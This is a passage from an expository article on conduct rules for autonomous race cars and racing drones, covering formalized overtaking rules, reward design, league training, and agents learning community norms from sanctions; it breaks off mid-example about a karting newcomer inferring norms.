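- **Right of way:** The attacker gains it by coming within two car lengths of the defender while at least half a car's width to one side. That is the side on which it may pass.
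- **Duty to yield:** The defender must then leave 1.5 car widths of space on that side, or whatever space there was at that moment if there was less.
- **Responsibility for collisions:** The attacker must avoid them throughout the manoeuvre.

The one-motion rule counts the defender's moves, whereas this regulation reserves a strip of track for the attacker. The defender may weave freely outside the strip. This avoids having to decide what counts as a second move, and an attacker with right of way knows where it can safely put its car.

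Prignoli and colleagues made only the attacker responsible for collisions because, if the defender also had to avoid them, an attacker could drive at it and force it off its racing line. GT Sophy's first collision penalty had left it vulnerable to the same kind of tactic.

The regulation is less clear about what happens when a defender fails to yield. A defender might suddenly move across when an attacker with right of way is beside it and has no time to brake. The defender has broken its duty, but the attacker was responsible for avoiding collisions "throughout", so someone would have to decide which failure matters more. This never came up in the simulations because the defender always obeyed.

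### How a rule becomes an inequality

The planner represents right of way with a variable δ, which is 1 if the attacker has it on a given side and 0 otherwise. The defender's path must then satisfy

required space − actual space ≤ M(1 − δ)

where M is a number larger than any possible shortfall. When δ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the defender must leave at least the required space. When δ is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality has no effect. The planner looks for the best path that satisfies all such inequalities over the next second. Unlike Huang and colleagues' penalty of 15, this is a true constraint, and no gain in position can make up for breaking it.

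Formalizing the rule required choosing when to record the cars' positions, which the wording leaves open. The program saves both positions when the attacker comes within two car lengths, and uses them to decide whether the attacker has right of way. An attacker that arrives directly behind the defender, in its slipstream, and then pulls out does not get right of way. It would have to drop back beyond two lengths and approach again, already off to one side. Someone who read only the verbal rule might reasonably expect right of way to begin when the attacker pulled out. The choice has a large effect because the slipstream pass is one of the standard moves in racing.

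Prignoli and colleagues tested the planner in 100 simulated duels on the Modena circuit. The attacker could accelerate, brake and corner harder than the defender, so it was fast enough to pass. A version of the attacker that treated the defender's path as a fixed prediction completed 29% of its passes, while one that took the defender's duty to yield into account completed 96%.

The difference came largely from places where the racing line crosses from one side of the track to the other. The first attacker predicted that the defender would follow that line into its path, so it backed out. The second predicted that the rule would keep the defender where it was. Accounting for the rule made the second attacker bolder, even though both had to meet the same standard for avoiding collisions.

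The attacker's boldness depends on the defender following the rules. Huang and colleagues' attackers merely failed to pass when they trusted a defender that ignored the rules. An attacker that plans only one second ahead at full racing speed might notice the violation too late to avoid a crash.

### Limits on changing lanes

An earlier paper, *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022), lets a car change lanes only a fixed number of times on each straight, but without limit in curves. A car following another must also keep a larger safety distance than one racing side by side, which makes the following car responsible for avoiding rear-end collisions.

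The limit on lane changes applies to both cars, whether or not anyone is being blocked. Each car's lane changes are counted separately, so an attacker cannot exploit the rule by weaving behind a defender that is driving straight. A driver who changes lanes too often with nobody nearby also breaks the rule.

Thakkar and colleagues also split planning into two levels. An upper planner divides the track into lanes and checkpoints. Once a second, it searches up to eight checkpoints ahead, discarding any choice that would exceed the lane limit or put both cars in the same place at nearly the same time. A lower controller steers towards the chosen positions, updating its commands 50 times a second.

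They built two lower controllers, one trained with reinforcement learning and one that solves a simplified mathematical game. For comparison, they also had each one follow a fixed racing line, and they trained a fifth controller by reinforcement learning alone, without an upper planner. Each of the five drove 400 two-kart races in a simulator, half on an oval and half on a more complicated track. The table gives the average number of offences per race.

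| Controller | Illegal lane changes | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Upper planner with reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Upper planner with simplified game | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| Fixed line with reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Fixed line with simplified game | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The upper planner with reinforcement learning won about 90% of its races and had the second-best conduct record. The simplified game on a fixed line had the best conduct record but won at most a quarter of its races. Its designers had tuned it to stay well clear of other cars, and it rarely had a reason to leave its line.

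In the second row, the upper planner discarded every illegal lane change it could foresee, yet the kart still made more than one per race. By the time a plan was ready, the kart had moved on and might already have changed lanes. The lower controller then swerved across to catch up with the new plan, which used up another change. Exact rules therefore don't guarantee good behaviour, because a plan that satisfies every rule can still produce an illegal manoeuvre when the car carries it out late.

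The reinforcement-learning version handled outdated plans better, partly because its reward included small penalties for swerving and collisions, which trained it to smooth out such plans instead of following them exactly. The same kind of penalty was much less effective without an upper planner. The fifth controller, trained with the penalty but no upper planner, made over three illegal lane changes per race on the oval, the only kind of track it had trained on.

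*Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) tested the same controllers in teams of two. The upper planner with reinforcement learning again won the most races, 254 of 384, but it averaged 1.61 offences per race, hardly fewer than the 1.67 for reinforcement learning alone.

Team racing also produced a tactic that the rules did not cover. In one race, a kart blocked an opponent by slowing down in front of it so that a team-mate could get past. The rules only required the kart to stay within its lane limit and keep its distance. Thakkar and colleagues present this as the sort of tactic that expert human drivers use. Formula 1 forbids driving "unnecessarily slowly", so its stewards might have had to consider whether helping a team-mate made the slow driving necessary.

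### Flags and assigned roles for full-size cars

Organisers of full-size driverless races have taken a more practical route, designing the contest so that fewer situations need judgement. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, university teams write software for identical race cars. For its first head-to-head competition, in Las Vegas in January 2022, the organisers gave each car a role. The defender held an assigned line at a set speed while the attacker tried to pass it. The cars then swapped roles, and the speed rose until one could not complete the pass. The defender was not allowed to resist the pass, so officials did not have to decide whether it had defended fairly.

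The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), which held its first event in April 2024, also supplies identical cars and forbids teams from sending them commands during a race. Hoffmann and colleagues describe its early formats, which included a four-car final and an attack-and-defend competition in which two cars ran twice and swapped their starting order for the second run. Race control could tell a car how fast to go, whether it was allowed to overtake and how far back to follow.

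*Mission Performance* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2026) describes the signals used in A2RL's second season, in 2025. During the laps before the start, the leader was limited to 100 km/h. A green flag then removed the limit and allowed overtaking. After an incident, a yellow flag limited every car to 80 km/h. Officials can check whether a car kept to this exact limit, whereas Formula 1 drivers may have to show that they slowed down enough.

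The league also had an exact rule for giving way. When a car came within 15 metres of the one ahead, the leading car had to move off the racing line and leave at least 3.5 metres between itself and the edge of the track on the overtaking side. At 70 metres per second, a speed these cars can reach, a car covers 15 metres in about a fifth of a second. In Formula 1, an attacking driver is entitled to room only after getting partly alongside, so the league's rule helps attackers much more. The rule is easy to apply largely because it removes most of the hard defending that stewards argue about.

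### What happened in the races

In the 2024 attack-and-defend competition, the Munich car was following an opponent and predicted that the opponent would aim for the apex of the next corner. The opponent braked earlier than expected, and the two collided. Agents trained only by self-play run the same risk when they meet human drivers.

The Munich car was at fault under a rule that makes the attacker responsible for collisions. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the crash to their software's prediction and do not mention a ruling by officials. Before the four-car final, they simulated overtaking extensively to avoid another crash. The car started third, passed both cars ahead of it and won.

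The second season's final, on 15 November 2025, had six cars. On the sixth lap, the car from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia lost more than two seconds while lapping a slower one. The car behind came within 15 metres, so the Modena car moved off the racing line as the rule required. Its front tyres then slid more than usual. The software that managed its pace treated this as a sign of poor grip and made the car drive more cautiously in that part of the track.

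The extra caution let the follower stay within 15 metres there, so the Modena car had to keep yielding for another four laps. Lambertini and colleagues plan to make the software ignore data from such manoeuvres. That would fix the misreading of grip, but a follower could still keep a rival off its best line by staying close, whether or not it tried to pass. A human steward might decide after a lap or two that the attacker had had its chance to pass, but the rule, as Lambertini and colleagues describe it, depends only on distance.

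Rules written for two cars are also harder to apply in larger fields. A car in the middle of a group is attacking and defending at once, as Formula 1's stewards recognised in their instructions for the first lap in Mexico. If rivals come up on both sides, it may have to leave each of them 3.5 metres while also being responsible for not hitting the car in front. In the team races described by Thakkar and colleagues, two karts learned to approach an opponent from both sides so that it could block only one of them. Under a rule like the league's, the same approach could trap a car in the middle of the track.

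In September 2026 the league held its first race outside Abu Dhabi, with five cars at Imola in Italy (A2RL, 2026). The Emirati team Kinetiz won. Martins (2026) reported in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* that two cars collided at high speed and only two finished.

Exact rules would only partly help officials decide who was at fault in a crash. Suppose a rule requires the leader to give up the racing line when the following car is within 15 metres. The leader's sensors measure the gap as 15.2 metres and the follower's measure it as 14.8, so the leader keeps the line, the follower expects it to move, and they collide. Each acted correctly according to its own data. Officials can settle who had right of way by choosing which measurement to trust, but they would still have to judge, without help from the distance threshold, whether the follower should have noticed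 that the leader was not moving over.

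## Drone racing against a human pilot: avoiding collisions without a rule of etiquette

The organisers of driverless car races decide in advance which car has to give way. Researchers at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind gave their racing drones no such rule and trained them against varied opponents so that they would learn to avoid collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drones beat a champion human pilot and crashed less often than he did. It concludes that robots will learn to coexist with people through "the rigorous demands of multi-agent interaction" rather than through separate safety constraints.

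Each drone has four propellers, weighs 220 grams and reaches about 22 metres per second (80 km/h). A race is three laps of a 75-metre indoor circuit, with seven gates to pass on each lap. A collision between drones usually ends the race for both, whereas racing cars can often bump and carry on.

### What earned the drones reward

The drones trained in a simulator, where each one adjusted its thrust and rotation 50 times a second. At each step it received

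reward = progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + rank bonus

The four terms are:

- progress = metres gained towards the next gate since the last step
- rotation penalty = 0.005 × the drone's speed of rotation
- proximity penalty = (λ‖v‖ + 1) × e^(−7s) if the nearest rival is less than 20 cm away, otherwise 0
- rank bonus = 0.01 × (N − rank + 1) / N

Here N is the number of drones, ‖v‖ is the drone's speed in metres per second, and λ is the proximity coefficient, which the team set at 0.01. The quantity s depends on the distance to the rival, falling from 1 at 20 cm to 0 at 10 cm, roughly where the drones touch.

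For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, the proximity penalty is about 0.001 points at 20 cm from a rival, 0.04 at 15 cm and 1.2 at 10 cm. At that speed, the drone can gain 0.4 metres in a step, which adds 0.4 points, so the penalty outweighs the progress only when the rival is within about 12 cm. The penalty discourages the drone from closing the last few centimetres before a collision, but the drone can fly 25 cm from a rival at full speed without losing anything.

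A collision with another drone brings a further penalty of 1 point plus a small amount for speed, or about 1.2 points at 20 metres per second. It also ends the run nine times out of ten, which matters much more because the drone loses all its future progress. A drone that averages 15 metres per second earns 0.3 points of progress per step, so with the study's discount factor of 0.985, its future progress is worth about 0.3 / (1 − 0.985) = 20 points.

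The drones therefore had a selfish reason to avoid each other, which may be why they needed no rule of etiquette. But that reason protects a rival only when harming it would also set the drone back. A drone that crowded a rival into a gate without touching it would lose nothing and might gain a place.

The gain would be small, however. First place is worth 0.125 points per second more than second, compared with about 15 points per second for progress, so the drones were rewarded mainly for flying fast.

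### Five ways to practise

Geles and colleagues compared five training methods:

- **Single-agent:** The drone trains alone and receives no information about rivals.
- **Independent:** Four drones train together, each with its own network.
- **Self-play:** The drone races earlier versions of itself.
- **League play:** The drone races earlier versions of itself 75% of the time. Otherwise its opponents come from a fixed pool of 20, made up of four single-agent policies and 16 from independent training.
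- **League play without the attention encoder:** The opponents are the same, but the network receives information about them in a simpler form.

In league play, the single-agent opponents ignore other drones, so the learner has to practise avoiding drones that will not avoid it. The independent opponents add a variety of racing lines. GT Sophy's engineers had also found that training against a mix of opponents improved its conduct. The Zurich team saved a version of the learner every 100 rounds of training and favoured recent versions as opponents. By the end, the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest, but the learner still occasionally raced its early, clumsy versions.

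The attention encoder combines the positions and speeds of all the rivals into a summary that stays the same size however many rivals there are and doesn't depend on the order in which they are listed. The simpler network has ten slots for rivals and fills the empty ones with zeros. Without the encoder, drones crashed into gates more often than into rivals, and performed worse than drones that knew nothing about their rivals.

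Every learner began with gates twice the normal size and rivals it could not see or hit. Once the learner could fly, the simulator shrank the gates and made the rivals visible and solid. It also modelled downwash, the turbulent air beneath a drone's propellers, which can disturb another drone below.

### 64,000 simulated races

To compare the methods, the team took four versions of the policy from each, 20 in all. It drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from these and raced each line-up 64 times from different starting positions. The team measured completion, the share of the 21 gates that a drone passed before crashing. The team also raced copies of the same policy against one another.

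| Training method | Average lap in mixed races | Result in mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent | 5.02 s | Struggled against unfamiliar opponents | About 60% completion |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

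Agents trained through league play were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than those from single-agent training, a gap of about 45 cm on the track. Most crashes in the mixed races were collisions with rivals, not with gates or walls, so finishing depended largely on avoiding other drones.

The mixed races somewhat favoured league play, because many opponents came from single-agent and independent training, and league play had prepared its drones for both. As a separate check, policies also raced against copies of themselves. Self-play and league play did equally well with four copies, the number used in training, but league play held up better as the number increased. Its completion rate still fell to 56% with eight. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, league-play policies crashed 23% of the time and single-agent policies 78%.

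### Good coordination with the wrong partners

Independent training produced drones that almost never hit the partners they had trained with. Each settled on its own line through the gates, and the others learned to expect it there. If one drone always enters the first gate on the left, another on the right, a third high and a fourth low, they can fly close together with little need to react to one another. But four copies of the first drone will all head for the left side of the gate, and they have had little practice at resolving that conflict.

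*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) describes the same problem with two robots on a collision course. Robots that train together learn to swerve left or learn to swerve right, and either works as long as both do the same. This habit is like a norm that only the original partners know, so when robots from different training runs meet, half of the pairs will have incompatible habits and crash.

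One remedy is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary habits. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained agents with partners for whom interchangeable options had been shuffled, so a habit like "always left" stopped working. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, these agents scored higher with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

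League play, by contrast, teaches a drone to cope with other drones' habits, however arbitrary they are. Treutlein and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Agents that train together will pick one of the nine, but if agents that trained separately do the same, they match only one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. They would get 0.9 if they both pulled the 0.9 lever. An agent that practises against a varied population of trained pairs never learns this, because none of those pairs pulls that lever.

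A league can likewise teach a drone to survive among badly coordinated rivals without producing a convention that would help them all, such as passing on the left. Results from cooperative games suggest that training with varied partners does not always solve this problem. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trains an agent with 32 partners, each at three levels of skill. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooking game that requires two players to share information, agents trained this way with fewer partners scored well below self-play agents.

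It may be easier to tell an agent the convention. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had language models write their policies as computer programs, and got the best results so far on OvercookedV2. When they described human players' Hanabi conventions to the models in plain language, the resulting programs coordinated with an unfamiliar bot better than earlier methods did. This approach requires a convention that people can describe, and in many close races they would disagree about who should have given way.

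### Nine races against Marvin Schaepper

The human pilot in the Zurich study was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. After two hours of practice, he flew an identical drone while wearing video goggles. In the table, each drone in a race counts as one trial, so the 12 trials in the last row come from only four races.

| Race | Drones' completion | Schaepper's completion | Best first lap, drones / Schaepper |
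|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 trials) | 100% (10 trials) | 5.54 s / 6.63 s |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% (5 trials) | 53% (5 trials) | 5.76 s / 6.06 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% (12 trials) | 58% (4 trials) | 6.00 s / 6.55 s |

The drones finished ahead of the human pilot in nearly every race. The exception was a three-drone race in which two drones collided and he came second.

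Geles and colleagues attribute the human pilot's crashes to competitive pressure. He was usually behind, took increasing risks to catch up, and often hit a gate or lost control. His lap times fit this explanation. His best first lap against a single drone was more than half a second faster than his best alone, even though he had half as many attempts against the drone. He told the team that falling behind early often forces a pilot to take riskier lines.

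Geles and colleagues argue that the drones, unlike the human pilot, kept the same safety margins whether they were leading or trailing. But the drones rarely trailed him. Their best flying laps were almost equal, at 5.19 seconds for him and 5.10 for the drones, but he lost about a second on the first lap from a standing start. The team also points out that once a drone leads its only opponent, the risk of hitting that opponent almost disappears. The five duels therefore provide little evidence of how the drones would behave when stuck behind a person. The drones also had much less reason to take risks, because their reward for rank was small.

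In one of the duels, the autonomous drone and Schaepper's drone touched in mid-air. The study doesn't report who caused the contact or whether it ended his race. The autonomous drone completed all five duels, so it must have survived. Its completion score would have been 100% even if it had knocked his drone out of the race, because completion measures only whether a drone itself keeps flying.

Nine races, with one contact, are too few to estimate how often contact would occur. If the races were independent and alike, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to almost 50%. The lab's 2023 drone, Swift, was tested in more races, winning 15 of 25 against three champions, including six of nine against Schaepper, according to The Decoder's *AI drone soars to victory in races against human champions*.

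Schaepper also had less information than the autonomous drones. A system of 42 cameras tracked every drone in the arena, and each policy received the position and speed of all its rivals, including those behind it. Schaepper could see only what his drone's camera showed. An autonomous drone that had to rely on its own camera might lose track of him in a crowded gate.

### Interaction did not replace constraints

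Geles and colleagues write that the drones learned to keep safe margins "without explicit safety constraints". No rule overrode a drone's choices, but the reward did include penalties for proximity and collision.

Geles and colleagues tested four values of the proximity coefficient λ: 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A supplementary chart shows that all four gave laps between 4.95 and 4.99 seconds and completion between 80% and 95%. Lower values made the drones faster but riskier. However, setting λ to 0 removes only the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The "+1" in the formula and the fixed penalty for a collision remain. The experiment therefore shows that the drones can do without an extra penalty for fast approaches, but it does not show how they would fly with no penalty for getting too close.

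The comparison between methods is better evidence for the value of interaction. The independent, self-play and league-play drones differed mainly in whom they had practised against. When four copies of one policy raced together, the choice of training opponents raised completion from about 60% to about 90%. Training opponents therefore matter a great deal when the reward already discourages collisions.

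Drones trained together under a different reward flew much less considerately. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones mainly to win. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 more for completing a lap first. On their simpler track, which has six gate passes per lap, a drone earned 110 points for leading a whole lap and 30 for trailing. A drone that crashed lost only 2 points, plus whatever it would have earned by flying on.

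In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame. The drones also learned to fly more slowly and carefully once their opponent had crashed, because nobody could then take the lead from them. Their average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second.

These drones also had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. Against a drone that was trained with another method and flew poorly, the policy crashed in all three real races, twice while clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that more variety in training might help, which league play provides. But variety would not remove the incentive to force a rival into a gate.

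### Safe flying and fair flying

Geles and colleagues report that their drones learned to block opponents and to yield when overtaking was unsafe. They describe an overtake in detail but do not count the blocks or say how much room the blocked drones had. By their measure, a block that causes no crash is safe, even if it is unfair. Some designers of driverless race cars limit how often a car may move across to block, but the drones had no such limit.

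In human drone racing, officials deal with collisions. The international air sports federation's rules (FAI, 2026) provide for judges, penalties and disqualification, and allow a restart if drones collide before the first gate. The *Australian FPV Drone Racing Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2025) forbids pilots from intentionally causing mid-air collisions and lets officials decide the penalty. In the Zurich study, no official reviewed the contact with Schaepper or any of the blocks.

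An official would find it hard to apply the word "intentionally" to a learned policy. The team offers one way to examine what a drone has learned, using the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict how much reward the drone will collect from its current situation. The researchers varied the drone's position in the critic's input while keeping its rivals fixed. Predicted reward was low near the rivals and also in the space they were about to enter, so the critic had learned to anticipate where they were going. But because the critic predicts the drone's own reward, it can show that a position is bad for the drone, not whether flying there would be unfair to a rival.

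The Australian code also forbids teamwork that disadvantages other pilots in individual races. Schaepper faced three copies of one policy, which flew in tighter formations than he thought human pilots could sustain. He found that dense groups added to his mental workload and made it hard to anticipate the drones and plan a pass. Nothing suggests that the drones were cooperating against him, and their reward did not encourage it. Still, flying 25 cm apart at full speed was safe for them but made the race harder for him. A proximity penalty that covered a larger area around a human pilot's drone might help, but someone would have to decide how much space a pilot is entitled to.

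### What a winner-takes-all prize would encourage

In the simulated races, the single-agent policies won more often than any others, even though they failed to finish most races. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that these policies may be the better choice if only first place counts.

Whether a drone does better by flying recklessly or carefully can depend on how races are scored. Suppose a reckless drone wins 35% of its races, comes second in 5% and usually crashes in the rest, while a careful one wins 30% and comes second in 30%. If the winner gets 10 points and nobody else gets any, the reckless drone averages 3.5 points per race and the careful one 3. If second place earns s points, the averages become 3.5 + 0.05s and 3 + 0.3s, so awarding more than 2 points for second place is enough to give the careful drone the higher average.

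Research on human drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, also links incentives to risk, but less clearly. Becker and Huselid (1992) found in data from auto racing that the gap between prizes affected both drivers' performance and their safety. Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found that accidents increased across the field in NASCAR's play-off races, regardless of how close drivers were to the leaders. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, found that drivers took risks more because of rivals who could overtake them than because of a chance to move up. Schaepper was chasing, so his crashes seem to have come from trying to move up instead.

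Flatter prizes don't necessarily prevent aggressive driving either. NASCAR's prize money drops unusually little from one finishing place to the next, which economists usually attribute to the high cost of accidents. But Azevedo and Crooker's *Exploring the Incentive Structure of NASCAR Events* suggests, based on a model, that flat payouts can still produce aggressive driving when drivers also compete for bonus points and special awards.

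A prize affects how trained drones fly only through the engineers, who choose the training reward and decide which policy to enter. If only the winner is paid, each team has a reason to enter a single-agent policy as long as the other drones get out of its way. If every team does so, their drones will probably take similar lines to the first gate, where four copies of a single-agent policy had an 85% chance of colliding. A careful drone that held back at the start could then avoid the crash and win.

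## Learning a community's norms from its sanctions

The engineers of the racing drones wrote the penalties for collisions before training began. Someone who joins a karting club usually gets no complete list of what is forbidden, and has to watch what the other drivers do and whom they tell off. An agent could learn the same way from sanctions, which are visible penalties or signs of disapproval that show an offender and onlookers what is not allowed. Nobody would have to define the norm for the agent, but what it learned would depend on whether the community punished the right things.

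### Norms as classifications

Much of this research follows a framework by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which a rule sorts actions into violations and everything else. The classification is public, and ordinary members of the group punish violations. In medieval Iceland, for example, a "law speaker" declared what the rules were, but private citizens had to enforce them.

This definition leaves open whether a rule does any good. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. They call it silly if compliance has no direct material effect on others, as with a dress code, even if the people who follow it take it very seriously.

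The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned arrow-making by copying only the steps that help arrows fly would break the community's norms in the same way.

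### How silly rules can inform a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which silly rules help members find out whether the group still enforces its rules. A group starts with 100 members. In each interaction, an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one member, the victim, while another member is a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff to signal in advance that they will punish, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher.

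Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider complies and loses 1 if he does not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. They estimate this from experience:

estimated share of punishers = α / (α + β)

Here α is the number of punishers a member has met and β the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that represents earlier experience. In a settled group the starting values are 30 and 20, so the member estimates that 60% of the group are punishers, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. To simulate a loss of confidence, the researchers set the values to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, so members may leave a group that is worth staying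 in.

Silly rules give members more chances to see who punishes. If they govern 90% of interactions, a member sees ten signals for every important interaction. After the loss of confidence, and when signals placed little burden on members, about 75% of groups with this many silly rules still existed after 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right outcome because membership had become harmful.

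In a settled group, however, silly rules only take points away. A member is the victim half the time, so with 60% punishers an important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average. A punisher who has nine silly interactions for each important one must signal ten times. At 0.02 points per signal, the punisher loses 0.2 points, more than the important interaction earns, and in the simulations these groups soon collapsed. At 0.0005 points per signal, the loss is only 0.005 points.

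Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can differ between places for no reason, so an AI system should expect dress codes to vary more than rules against dangerous driving. They add that if the system cannot obey every rule, it should break the dress code before the driving rules. But in their simulations, group members always know which rules are silly. An AI system would have to infer this from enforcement, which may look equally strict for both kinds of rule.

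### How silly rules can provide practice

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports a different benefit. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents in a small two-dimensional world, eight at a time from a population of 12. Agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. Berries of one of the 24 colours are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

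Agents can also punish each other with a beam. In two of the three versions of the game, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see this itself. The beam has these effects:

| Agent hit by the beam | Punisher | Agent hit | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten a forbidden berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

When the game forbade no berries, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous one. When it forbade the poisonous berry, they did learn, and the group ended up with more points, even counting the points lost to punishment. When it also forbade a harmless berry, groups did better still in the middle of training, but the advantage did not last to the end. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a statistically significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After they corrected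 for making ten comparisons, only the fourth and fifth remained significant.

The explanation is that agents have to become good at punishing before any of them has a reason to comply. They spot an offender, chase it and aim the beam in the same way whichever berry it ate, so a second forbidden berry gives them more practice at punishing. Offenders are then punished sooner and more reliably, which makes it easier for them to connect the punishment with the berry. Agents still have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately.

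To check this, Köster and colleagues put individual agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more likely to avoid the poison. Populations that punished more in early training also spent less time poisoned later, but this correlation was clear only in populations without the silly rule.

An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), tested when the silly rule helps most. The benefit tended to be larger when there were more types of berry, when the poison took longer to act, or when more agents shared the world, but it did not grow steadily with any of these. Some populations relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but only ones without the silly rule.

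In both versions, the game defined what counted as an offence, marked offenders without error and rewarded agents for punishing them. Real communities have to do all of this themselves.

### Predicting what the group will punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the built-in classification. Their agents have to learn what the group disapproves of from a public record of who punished whom. The record includes every occasion when one agent could have punished another, and choosing not to counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where every moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk counts as approval of the other cars.

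Each agent trains its own classifier, which looks at the scene just before such an occasion and predicts the probability p of punishment. The error it tries to minimise is

error = −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

where z is 1 if punishment followed and 0 if it did not. If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of punishment, the error is about 0.1 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it doesn't.

The agent also receives an extra reward for punishing in line with this prediction:

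- +α if it punishes when p is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes when p is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The extra reward applies only to punishing others. An agent still has a reason to comply, because the first hit from another agent freezes it for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for a while.

The researchers tested these agents in two games where agents benefit from cooperating but have to agree on how. In one, 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two types of pollution. Groups with the classifier settled on one colour or one type of pollution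 more often than groups of ordinary agents, and earned more. They punished at least as often, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

The method magnifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early. Some groups settled on blue berries because early planting and punishment favored blue, even though no agent preferred it to red or green. An agent can therefore learn a community's norm correctly even if every member would be better off with a different one.

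The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway through. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden. But a classifier that has stopped learning cannot follow a later change in the norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns of a similar problem with robots that learn from old examples, such as children's stories, and so perpetuate outdated norms.

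### Inferring the rule itself

A classifier can predict punishment without identifying the rule that was broken. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, instead gave their agents a set of possible rules and had them estimate the probability of each. The rules include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as cleaners having to clean the river within 20 steps if it is more than 30% polluted.

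Their agents assume that everyone else knows the same norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. If a hungry agent walks past apples on someone else's territory, this is evidence of a rule against taking them, even if nobody is punished. The agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. There are too many combinations of rules to check them all, so the agent uses an approximation. It can then obey every rule whose probability exceeds a threshold, or draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities and obey those for a while.

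Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that this method takes orders of magnitude less experience than learning from sanctions by trial and error. Norms also survived when newcomers gradually replaced experienced agents. However, someone has to supply a language that can express the true norm. Each agent also assumes that everyone else knows the norms, which can mislead it when the others are still guessing.

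The same calculation works with sanctions. Suppose that a newcomer to a karting club thinks exactly one of three norms is in force:

- **A:** Do not move across a second time to block a rival.
- **B:** Do not touch another kart.
- **C:** Do not slow down to hold up a rival.

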